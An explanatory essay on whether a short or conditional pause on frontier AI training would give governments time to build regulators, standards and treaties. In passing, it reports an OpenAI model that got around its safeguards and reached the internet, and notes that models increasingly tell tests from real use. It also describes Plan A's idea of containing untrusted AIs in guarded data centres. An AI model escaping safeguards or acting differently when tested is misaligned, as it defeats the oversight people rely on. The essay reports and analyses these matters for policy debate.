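# Whether a short pause on frontier AI development can buy time to build regulation

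## What a pause would stop, and what would have to be built in the meantime

A pause on frontier AI development would temporarily stop the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies build at very high cost. The models that count as "frontier" change as the technology advances. One of the main arguments for a pause is that AI models change faster than laws and inspectorates do, so stopping training for some months might give governments time to catch up.

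People who take this argument seriously disagree about how long a pause would need to last. Some think a few months would be enough to get oversight started. Others think that is far too short, and that training should resume only once particular safeguards exist. A third group would build oversight without pausing development. Who is right depends largely on what a pause would stop and how much a government has to build before it can tell a company no.

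### How companies make a frontier model

Developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples while an algorithm adjusts its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. The result is a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't tailored to a particular task. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

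Better figures are available for some models. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists 95 days of training for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. These models, published between March 2023 and February 2025, each took about three months to train. Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training times have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because a developer could do better by waiting for improved chips and methods. The four figures above show no such growth, but it would be rash to assume that the large models of late 2026 will also take about three months.

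After pretraining, developers refine the base model by training it further on selected examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. This stage, usually called post-training, has no standard length, because developers alternate between training and testing until the model does what they want. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

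Developers then combine the model with filters, search tools and a user interface, test the whole system, and release it, sometimes to their own staff long before the public. How long the final tests take depends on the results. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI committed to more testing and security work on Astra, a model with worrying hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The 25 days between those dates do not include any earlier testing.

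The stages overlap. A company can prepare data for its next model while it post-trains the current one and sells the one before.

### What stops, and what goes on

Most proposals for a training pause apply to runs above a stated size, usually measured in compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into a run. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), a companion to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause, the Future of Life Institute called compute a good proxy for a model's power and said a pause would not affect other AI research or systems already on the market. Chip production, data collection, experiments below the threshold, and customers' use of existing models would also continue. Some of this work accumulates, and developers could use it all at once when the pause ended. This stock of unused progress is usually called an overhang.

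How much a pause would stop depends on how it is worded. Suppose a six-month pause bars new training runs but lets companies finish the ones they have started. A company that began a 90-day run the day before would have a new base model halfway through the pause, and could spend the other half post-training it. A compute threshold also fits some stages of training better than others. Pretraining uses enormous amounts of compute in one long run, which makes it the easiest stage to define and measure. Post-training uses much less, so a threshold designed for pretraining could leave most of it unrestricted, even though many recent gains have come from it.

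The pauses that AI companies took in 2026 each covered only part of development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release, while other training continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that work on customer products also continued. In November, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, instead postponed pretraining its next model. In response to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which passed on the news, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use the compute to post-train them. The reader had no evidence of this, but the same question applies to any pause that covers only one stage of training.

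Pauses also differ in how they end. A short pause lasts up to about a year and has an end date from the start. A conditional pause ends when stated conditions are met, whatever the date. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until new security requirements were in place, then restarted it on 28 August. A pause can also combine a set length with conditions. Anthropic's delay has a minimum of six weeks, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company will extend it if security has not improved enough by January.

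Pacing slows development without stopping it. For example, Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on more capable successors, as Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. People use the word "pacing" loosely, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies it to limits on compute or on the use of AI to automate AI research, and not to longer waits before public release. A company that keeps a finished model off the market for six months can still build better ones during that time. A release delay therefore gives a regulator more time to examine one model but doesn't slow the development of the next.

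### The parts of a working regulator

Suppose a pause provides the extra months. "Regulation" can mean a single statute, but someone also has to carry out inspections. To keep a dangerous model off the market, a government needs at least seven things.

Regulation needs a legal mandate, the law or order that gives a regulator its powers. Without one, officials can advise and publish, but companies can refuse to answer their questions. It also needs money and staff, including people who understand frontier models, whom AI companies also want to hire. Finally, it needs rules that tell developers what to do, and measurable standards so that different inspectors judge compliance in the same way. For example, "A model must not give serious help with building a biological weapon" is a rule. A standard would name the test, its conditions and the score at which the model fails.

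Authorised assessors, who may work for the state or for private firms it has approved, then have to run the test. In an audit, they check from outside whether a company does what the rules or its own policies require. In certification, they formally find that a product or organisation meets a standard. The regulator uses their findings to decide whether to grant or refuse a licence or order a model withdrawn, and it backs its decisions with penalties. The law that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has outlined would use most of this system. According to UA.News's summary, companies would assess risks before each training run, public agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban a release.

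Some of these parts have to wait for others.

| Part | What has to exist first | What can start early |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Enough votes, or an older law broad enough to use | Drafting |
| Money and staff | A budget, and for permanent posts usually the mandate | Borrowing experts from other agencies |
| Rules | The mandate | Drafts and consultation |
| Measurable standards | A rule that says what to measure, and tests that work | Research on tests, voluntary standards |
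| Authorised assessors | A standard to assess against, and a body that approves assessors | Training, trial audits against company policies |
| Decisions | Binding rules, and evidence from assessors | Informal advice to companies |
| Penalties | A breach of a binding rule or order | Setting the scale of fines in the law |

The longest sequence of steps runs from the mandate through rules, standards and assessors to the first decision. A government can shorten the wait by working on several steps at the same time, and a pause would be a natural time to do that. It can also issue an interim rule that is binding immediately and take public comment afterwards. This saves months of consultation, but the government would still need a test and people qualified to run it.

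Standards are probably the weakest part of frontier AI regulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so testing may miss a dangerous ability. A parliament can pass a law in days, but it cannot set the date by which researchers will have found tests that work. In the meantime, it could still require cruder measures that don't depend on predicting a model's behaviour, such as secure model storage, incident reports, or access for inspectors.

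Regulators may need access to company information early. Companies have reasons to withhold it, and the same survey finds that outsiders know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally. It is hard to write a good standard for a system one has not been allowed to see, so it may be worth giving regulators the power to demand documents before the rest of their mandate is ready.

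A new regulator would, however, have existing work to build on. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and a few governments have begun to turn some of these practices into legal duties. The regulator would also have very few companies to oversee. Perhaps the most direct way a pause on large training runs could help is by keeping the number of large new models roughly constant while the regulator learned to do its job.

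### Five dates for timing an institution

Saying that a regulator took two years to build is unclear without a start and end date. Using the same five dates for each regulator makes the build times comparable. The table uses an invented case in which a country with no inspection of large battery warehouses sets up an inspectorate after a fire.

| Date | What it marks | Invented case | Months since trigger |
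|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The accident, warning or proposal from which the count begins | A warehouse burns down, 1 March 2030 | 0 |
| Mandate | The law or order that gives a body its powers | Parliament passes a battery safety law, 1 June 2031 | 15 |
| Opening | The body starts work with its own staff and budget | The inspectorate opens, 1 January 2032 | 22 |
| First binding decision | The first licence, refusal, order or penalty | It refuses a licence to one warehouse, 1 September 2032 | 30 |
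| Full coverage | The body has examined everything that its mandate requires | It finishes the last of 600 warehouses, 1 March 2036 | 72 |

This inspectorate took 15 months, 30 months or six years to build, depending on how the time is counted, so a minister could truthfully say 15 months and an opponent six years.

The dates also show that a pause's start date matters as much as its length. A six-month pause on building new warehouses, starting on the day of the fire, would have ended nine months before the law passed. A six-month pause starting when the law passed would have ended a month before the inspectorate opened. Even a six-month pause starting on opening day would have ended two months before the first binding decision, though a nine-month pause from that day would have covered it.

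In practice, a government may open an office before giving it a mandate. A new body may also take over the staff and rulebook of an old one, which makes the time it took to build look shorter than it was. The trigger is the least certain of the five, since most disasters have earlier warnings that a historian could choose instead.

The hypothetical inspectorate took three and a half years to get from its first decision to full coverage because it had 600 warehouses to visit. An AI regulator could visit a handful of companies in less time, but it would also have to examine each new model, and perhaps each major update. Its coverage could be complete one month and out of date a few months later.

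### Why the question is live in December 2026

The companies have already begun to slow down voluntarily. Lotz reports that Anthropic will not start pretraining its next model before January, and that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Lotz also reports that OpenAI's leaders want limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for a slowdown and a law instead. President Trump rejects even a slowdown because he says China would catch up, as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "anything to control and stifle SI" (super intelligence). Reports differ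 on whether he also ruled out "robust" regulation (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*) or "globalist" regulation (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). The second would leave more room for a national law. The next day he said that he and President Xi of China had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but he gave no specifics, according to L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).

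## The case that a short pause is enough to begin

The best-known request for a short pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed it.

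Russell said in the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about* that the technology was moving fast, that governments tend to move slowly, and that nobody had yet developed the regulation to go with it. A pause of a few months might be long enough to start developing that regulation, though it would not be long enough to finish.

### What the letter asked for

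The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, researchers would concentrate on making existing systems safer and easier to understand.

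The Future of Life Institute wanted to measure the threshold by GPT-4's training compute, but OpenAI had not published that figure. A chart in the institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a companion paper for governments, relies on an outside estimate. An inspector in 2023 would have needed OpenAI's help to find out exactly where the threshold was.

The letter describes two separate jobs. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write and put into practice a shared set of safety protocols, with outside experts auditing them. Any system that followed the protocols was supposed to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". At the same time, developers were to help policymakers speed up work on seven other things:

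- new regulatory authorities for AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools for spotting synthetic content and tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The signatories set no date for finishing anything on this list. They asked only for governments and developers to "dramatically accelerate" it.

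### Six months to finish, or to start?

Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its FAQ that the governance work "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". According to the companion paper, its recommendations might not be fully achievable in six months either, but a pause would "hold the moving target still" while policymakers laid the foundations.

It is hard to tell from the paper how much would have to be in place to count as a foundation. For some of its recommendations, governments could save months by copying good existing drafts. Its auditing scheme adapts the "conformity assessments" in the European Union's draft AI Act, and its national AI agency follows a 2021 blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek, in which the agency can define which systems it oversees, demand impact assessments and enforce its findings. Other recommendations were further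 off. The paper's American example is a bill, announced by Representative Ted Lieu, to create a commission that would work towards an agency. Congress would probably have had to legislate twice before the agency could open, and six months is very little time for that.

The Future of Life Institute was less consistent about when the pause would end. It asked for "at least 6 months" in the letter and six months in the FAQ, but in the companion paper it described a pause that would last until labs had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Nobody knew how to demonstrate that for a frontier model, so a pause on those terms could have lasted for years. Anyone who thinks a short pause is enough has to treat that standard as a later goal rather than a condition for resuming training.

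### Freeing expert attention

Supporters of a short pause have four main arguments, and each needs different things to be true. The one about expert attention goes roughly like this:

1. Few people understand frontier models well enough to write rules and tests for them.
2. While companies keep training stronger models, these people spend their time building or examining the latest one.
3. If the largest training runs stop, they will have time to work on rules and tests.
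4. So a pause speeds up regulation.

The first premise was plausible in 2023. The companion paper cites an estimate that only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on making AI safe, though it says the true number was probably higher.

The third premise is weaker. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and a pause on large runs would leave them plenty of other work. The institute replies that labs neglect safety partly because they are racing each other, so a public commitment by all of them to pause would relieve the pressure. This seems right, but the relief would be temporary, because a company that expects the race to restart after six months has good reason to start preparing early in the pause.

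Governments may also need experts less than they need votes and money, without which a regulator can't use much expertise. The Future of Life Institute (2024) celebrated "an unbelievable amount of progress and momentum" in its newsletter a year after the letter, even though no pause had happened. A pause might have produced more, and the letter itself probably caused some of the momentum. Still, it's difficult to argue that governments can't get started while training continues if the institute thinks they did.

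The "moving target" version of the argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone changing jobs. If the most capable model stays the same for six months, a test researchers design in the first month will still be relevant in the sixth. The pause would also have to limit post-training, or the model's capabilities would keep changing.

### A deadline for decisions

Politicians often postpone difficult decisions until they face a deadline. A pause with a fixed end would give them one. Everyone would know when companies could start training stronger models, and no minister would want to be unprepared. So, the argument goes, governments would settle questions during the pause that they would otherwise leave open. The institute comes close to making this argument when it writes in the FAQ that a pause can "help channel the political will".

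Whether a pause with a fixed end date pushes legislators to pass a law depends on who suffers if they miss the deadline. When the United States Congress misses a budget deadline, parts of the government shut down and voters blame its members. But if a pause ends without a law, companies go back to training, so anyone who opposes regulation can get what they want by waiting. The deadline puts most of the pressure on people who already want a law.

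If the default were reversed, so that training could not resume until the legislature had voted, the companies would have a strong interest in getting it to vote. But this would be a conditional pause, which might never end. In an online debate about pausing AI, summarised in Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), Matthew Barnett pointed out that some supposedly temporary moratoria became permanent.

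A deadline is much more useful when one official can act alone than when the decision needs a majority that doesn't exist. For example, a minister with the necessary powers can promise an interim rule on incident reports by a certain date, and the press can check whether the minister issued it.

### Practice for a later pause

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, replies in *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (June 2026) to people who want to pause at some point, but not yet. Some of them want to wait for more advanced models that could help with safety research. Others think there is only enough political goodwill for one pause of a few months and don't want to waste it.

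Grace answers that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment it becomes necessary. Stopping takes time, and development continues in the meantime. She also thinks that pausing now would make a later pause more likely. Put as premises and a conclusion, her argument is:

1. A time may come when a pause is urgent.
2. People are usually better at something important if they have done it before.
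3. An early pause would leave behind the machinery for pausing, and would show doubters that it can be done.
4. So it is worth pausing before the danger is obvious.

Grace doesn't say how long the first pause should be, but her argument fits a short one, since a rehearsal doesn't have to last as long as the pause it prepares for. The argument still partly holds if no new law has passed by the end of the first pause.

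One reader of the post replied that governments can build most of this machinery without a pause. They could work out now how to verify a pause, even if the best time for one is more than a year away. The reader also thought that few people believe AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, that this is a bigger obstacle than a sense of impossibility, and that a successful pause would do little to persuade the rest.

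Governments could learn some things from a real pause that they could not learn from a plan, such as whether companies try to hide training runs, whether inspectors can make sense of computing records, and whether courts uphold the order to stop. But they would learn this only if they checked compliance themselves. When a company halts its own training, as OpenAI did for two weeks in 2026, its engineers get practice at stopping, but government inspectors get very little practice unless they take part.

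A first pause could also make a second one harder. Many people who accepted the first Covid lockdowns resented the later ones. Grace expects the opposite with AI, because she thinks the public dislikes the technology but feels powerless, and would become more active after seeing institutions change its course. This is a guess, though an AI pause would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown, since people could keep using existing models. The greater danger is probably a pause that achieves nothing visible, which opponents would cite against the next one. So the argument from practice still depends partly on what governments do with the time.

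### A request that many people can accept

The last argument is political. People who worry about AI disagree about how dangerous it is and how long development should stop, but most of them could accept a six-month pause that affects only a few companies. With such broad support, they may win this short pause, which is better than none, while a smaller group asking for more would fail.

The letter is good evidence that a modest request attracts support. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of large language models. The institute also presented the drawbacks as small, writing in the FAQ that the pause concerned a "very small pool of actors" and was too short for other countries to catch up.

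It is much weaker evidence that the support would last once people had to decide on a policy. The organisers of the 2023 debate couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Alexander calls the letter a "watered-down compromise" that people signed to show support for one of the positions behind it. Some wanted a regulator and others wanted a total stop. They could all agree on six months because they didn't have to agree on what should happen afterwards.

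Some of the letter's backers seem to have treated it mainly as a way to start a conversation. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said six months later that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who signed the letter, said in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that he and others had wanted to see how people would respond, and he called the results "mindblowing". The letter succeeded by that standard, but that doesn't show that the pause it requested was good policy.

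A modest pause may also be easy to accept because it stops very little. Alexander reports that most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. The objection that a pause would stop very little is weaker now than in 2023. Anthropic postponed pretraining in November 2026, so at least one company apparently had a large run coming up soon.

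### What if governments waste the time?

Even if all of this goes well, it could still produce no regulation, because a pause on companies does not oblige a government to act. Alexander objects that when a simple pause ends, everyone is roughly where they began. They may be worse off, because of overhang and because any rivals who kept training have caught up. He accepts that the time could help society prepare, but adds that preparation needs a plan.

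The institute published its plan in a companion paper three weeks after the letter, with recommendations on auditing, computing power, agencies, liability, leaks, research funding and AI-generated content. But it offered these recommendations to governments whether or not the labs paused. If a government can begin all of this work without a pause, the pause is worth having only if it makes the work faster or better.

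Six months of public alarm about AI was not enough to guarantee new laws either. By the end, there had been hearings and a good deal of drafting, but Marcus said that no new laws had passed and complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action." Nobody had paused, however, so this does not show that governments would waste a real pause.

In March the Future of Life Institute had wanted a pause to make room for regulation. By September its emphasis had changed, and its staff were asking for registration of large computing resources, audits, and licences that depend on developers proving their systems safe. Tegmark told Albergotti that such standards would themselves lead to a pause on some current work, because companies would have to wait until they could meet them.

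David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, addressed the problem of wasted time more directly. He proposed pausing only until governments had set up a monitoring agency, which would then let minor systems through quickly and examine frontier models for signs of danger. Governments could not simply wait for this pause to expire, because it would not end until the agency existed. But it would no longer be a short pause with a fixed end, and would last three years if setting up the agency took that long.

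One compromise is to keep an end date but tie it to a legislative timetable. Suppose a law imposes a nine-month pause. It gives inspectors access to company records by month two, requires the government to appoint the head of a new regulator by month four, and schedules a vote on permanent rules for month eight. If the government or legislature misses any of these deadlines, the law extends the pause once, by three months. Companies would then have a reason to help meet the deadlines, and would still know that training could resume within a year.

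A timetable set in law needs a legislature that is already willing to act, since it has to pass that law and could later repeal it. Companies that pause voluntarily can't impose one, because they can announce that they will wait for a vote but can't make anyone hold it. A legislature could also meet every date by passing a law that does almost nothing, so a timetable is most useful for steps that outsiders can easily check, such as appointing the regulator's head and showing inspectors the records.

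## The case that months are too few and a pause should end on conditions

A pause with an end date runs out whether or not anyone has learned how to make the next models safe. For that reason, some supporters of a pause think a short one isn't enough, however well governments use the time. They would rather have a pause that ends when certain conditions are met, even if that takes decades.

Most people who want a pause to last until certain conditions are met are thinking about superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They worry mainly about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. They think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that getting it wrong could kill everyone. Anyone who thinks that risk is close to zero has little reason to accept such a long pause.

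### How long, and why

PauseAI, a campaign group active in more than 15 countries, wants a pause of "indeterminate length", not the six months proposed in the 2023 open letter. According to PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, training should resume when there is a good enough consensus that developers know how to build aligned AI, however powerful, and when systems exist for building it carefully and democratically. The group gives no number of years because nobody knows when that will be. PauseAI (2024) accepts that alignment could be unsolvable, and says that governments should then never allow anyone to train such AI.

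In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from superintelligence, draft a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 calculations, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 needed, and restricts research into better training methods. The agreement would have no expiry date, and the researchers expect the halt to last "potentially decades".

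They choose such a long period because they don't know how hard alignment is. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can cut short. They add that even if alignment turned out to be quick, leaders would probably want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentration of power.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, lays out a year-by-year scenario, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence for good, only slow it down until the world is ready.

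Plan A includes a good deal of AI training. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that companies would keep building stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and use those AIs to work on alignment. He gives four reasons for not taking much longer than a decade or two:

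- Arms control deals tend to fall apart eventually.
- Inspectors might miss about 1.5% of the world's AI chips, and a country that hid them could gain a decisive lead in somewhat over a decade.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so dangerous training would eventually fit on hardware too small for anyone to police.
- A long delay leaves people exposed to wars and pandemics that AI might have helped prevent.

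Scher and colleagues start from how long the science might take, while Plan A starts from how long a deal might hold. Even the people who chose the ten years do not treat the figure as firm. The scenario also includes a "Plan S", which one reader described as an attempt to buy more than 25 years. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument in 2023. He thought adequate protection would need much better information security, which could take years to build, and alignment breakthroughs that nobody could put a date on, so even decades might not be enough. If everyone shared his views, he would have stopped development until it was clear how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then stopped again after that step. But he thought campaigning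 was more likely to produce a partial pause, and he was unsure whether that would do any good. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so his support for stopping was not self-serving.

### Institutional time and scientific time

People who say that months are too few often conflate the claim that institutions take years to build with the claim that the safety science those institutions would apply takes years to develop. A person can believe either claim without the other, and the two claims imply different kinds of pause.

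Suppose a government needs *I* years to set up a regulator, and researchers need *S* years to find a dependable way of showing that a model is safe. Both can work at the same time. Once both have finished, the regulator needs another *A* years to turn the findings into standards and train assessors. The pause then lasts

*L* = max(*I*, *S*) + *A*.

If setting up the regulator takes one year, the science takes twelve and the last step takes one, the pause lasts thirteen years, because the first two happen at the same time. Setting up the regulator in six months would not shorten it. If the science takes only one year and the regulator takes three, the pause lasts four years, and setting up the regulator faster would shorten it a lot.

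In its second year, the regulator in the thirteen-year case might receive an application to train a stronger model when nobody can tell whether the model will be safe. Refusing such applications would continue the pause through licensing, while approving one would give up the condition the pause was supposed to enforce. Scher and colleagues make this point against plans to license AI development, arguing that regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either.

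The proposed agreement's timetable shows that setting up institutions can take much less time than doing the science. On the first day, authorities would find and start monitoring every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, or the equivalent. They would reach clusters of more than 1,000 by day 10, more than 100 by day 100, and about 16 in the second year. Most of the monitoring would therefore be in place within two years, while the halt might last for decades. Plan A has a similar gap. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready, while the alignment work would continue until about 2040.

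These figures make institutions look faster than they are. The treaty timetable starts when the agreement enters into force, and it depends on governments having already mapped the larger clusters and trained staff. Scher and colleagues propose six stages, with the ban only in the fourth, after joint declarations, information-sharing, verification trials and negotiations. They don't date the stages, but they mention that the START nuclear treaty followed nine years of intermittent talks. Institutions could also take a very long time to act if we count from the first warning.

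Anyone who thinks a short pause is enough must therefore argue either that *S* is small or that the regulator can begin with a less demanding condition. The second argument is reasonable for dangers such as theft, which cruder measures like secure storage can reduce. But those measures don't stop people from losing control of a superintelligence, and for that danger the length of the pause depends on the science.

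The institutions would still be necessary even if alignment were solved. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* points out that one friendly AI does not necessarily stop other people's unfriendly ones.

### Does the science need stronger models?

The calculation above treats *S* as fixed, but a pause could change it. If researchers can only learn to align powerful models by studying them, a complete stop would slow the science and lengthen the pause.

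PauseAI partly accepts this. It would let an international agency approve particular training runs if developers could assure their safety, so that researchers could learn from larger systems. Plan A depends on the same idea much more heavily. It describes billions of genius-level AIs doing alignment research inside guarded data centres, watched by humans and other AIs. This is meant to work even if the AIs are not fully trustworthy, because they could not get out.

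Scher and colleagues consider this kind of plan an irresponsible gamble. The first AIs able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and better ones would be more dangerous. People would also have to be confident that the AIs were either already aligned or under control, and Scher and colleagues doubt that either would be true. If they are right, people following Plan A would spend the decade building the dangerous AI it is meant to protect against. But the halt they propose could, if they are wrong, leave human researchers struggling for decades with a problem that AI could have solved in a few years.

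Karnofsky thought in 2023 that people could already learn a huge amount by studying existing models. Models have become far more capable since then, so there is probably less need to train stronger ones for research. This does not settle whether AI should do the research itself, which is the main difference between Plan A and the treaty. Plan A's dates are also rather imprecise. Alexander describes about ten years of research starting in the mid-2030s, yet in the scenario governments trust the AIs with control of nuclear weapons around 2040, only about five years later.

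### Who decides that training can resume

| Proposal | Length | What would end the pause | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | No set length | Consensus that developers can build aligned AI, with democratic control | An international agency would approve training runs |
| Scher and colleagues | No expiry, potentially decades | A record of solved alignment problems, consensus that the methods work, controls on misuse and proliferation, and a monitored global project | The United States and China, by consensus |
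| AI Futures Project (Plan A) | About ten years | Great confidence that the AIs are aligned | The United States and China, raising the ceiling together |
| Karnofsky | Perhaps decades, with restarts | A way to go slightly further at negligible risk | No named body |

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed account of how the decision to end a pause would be made. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and each member could veto changes proposed by the treaty's technical staff. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten the limits for thirty days. Loosening them would require both governments to agree, so a country that was behind in AI could keep the ban going for reasons unrelated to safety. The council would hold a review conference every three years, but the restrictions would continue if the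 conference reached no agreement.

Other versions give the public a say. Lord Hunt, a Labour member of Britain's House of Lords, supports a prohibition that lasts until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in (Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). Requiring public buy-in would keep scientists from deciding alone how much risk everyone else should bear. But Hunt doesn't explain how to measure buy-in, and a poll and a referendum could easily produce different results.

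The most important choice may be whether training continues or stops when safety tests are inconclusive. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a treaty under which countries pause training only when government AI safety institutes find that the risks have become unacceptable. Under PauseAI's proposal, training stops until someone shows that it is safe. Inconclusive results would therefore allow training under the first proposal and forbid it under the second, and such results are likely to be common because of the evaluation gap.

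### Could it become permanent?

An open-ended pause may never end. PauseAI takes this risk seriously and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries that fear of AI could eventually make all AI development taboo. People would then lose its benefits, including protection from other disasters. Temporary bans can last a long time, as Europe's pause on approving new genetically modified crops did.

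PauseAI replies that governments should state clearly when development can resume, and should ban only the largest general models. This only partly answers the objection, because PauseAI also accepts that nobody may ever meet the condition. A more direct reply would be that if superintelligence can never be safe, it should be banned permanently. But the ban would also cover models far less capable than superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the compute of some models that existed by 2025, though they would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

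Karnofsky's version deals with the objection better. He would allow a small advance whenever people could show that its risk was negligible, so training could restart without proof that AI would be safe however powerful it became.

Supporters of a long pause also face the opposite risk, that it could collapse. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, inspectors who started by monitoring clusters of 16 chips would have to monitor single chips after about two and a half years to keep the same assurance. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research that causes this progress. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Alexander fears that stopping such progress entirely could require authoritarian-seeming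 measures, which is one of his reasons for wanting to finish sooner. A pause of several decades is plausible only if Scher and colleagues are right that the research can be restricted.

### Vague or captured conditions

A reader commenting on *Is pausing AI possible* doubts that alignment has a well-defined end point, and asks advocates of a pause to say what would end it. PauseAI gives two answers on the same page. It says a pause should end when there is a good enough consensus, and also that development should resume when "provably safe" AI becomes possible. Experts might agree that a method works decades before anyone could prove it, if a proof is possible at all. Scher and colleagues are more specific and want a "years-long track record", but they don't say how many years and leave the details open.

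Vague conditions for ending a pause are easier for AI companies to influence. If the pause ends when experts agree that alignment is solved, companies would have a strong reason to hire and fund the experts who think it is. Leaving the decision to a council of two rival governments gives some protection, since no single company or country could end the pause. The protection is much weaker if both governments want the economic benefits and decide to relax the rules together.

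Governments could agree in advance on a measurable standard for some of the conditions, such as a team of professional hackers trying and failing to steal a model. The experts would then have less to argue about, but alignment, the condition that matters most to supporters of a long pause, would still depend on judgement.

### Keeping support for decades

A pause that lasts for decades has to survive many elections. Karnofsky thought that a pause made by executive order would be bad if the next party in power was likely to cancel it, enforcement was patchy, and chips and algorithms kept improving. He also worried that people might decide the pause's supporters had raised a false alarm, and that AI would then advance faster than if nobody had paused.

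PauseAI responds by organising voters. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, argue that politicians who privately agree with them will give in to industry lobbying unless a visible group of constituents holds them to their position. They describe a member of the European Parliament who supported their position but asked for more public backing. This is a sensible account of how a law could last, but the movement is still small. It had spent about $600,000 since 2023, its largest protest drew 300 people, and in 2026 it warned that its money would run out that October.

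Plan A aims to keep people's support by making them rich. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that "We're not exactly de-growthers". In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, but only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Every citizen receives a generous payment to make up for the lost wages. Voters might be grateful for the money, or they might want their jobs back and blame the agreement that allowed AIs to replace them.

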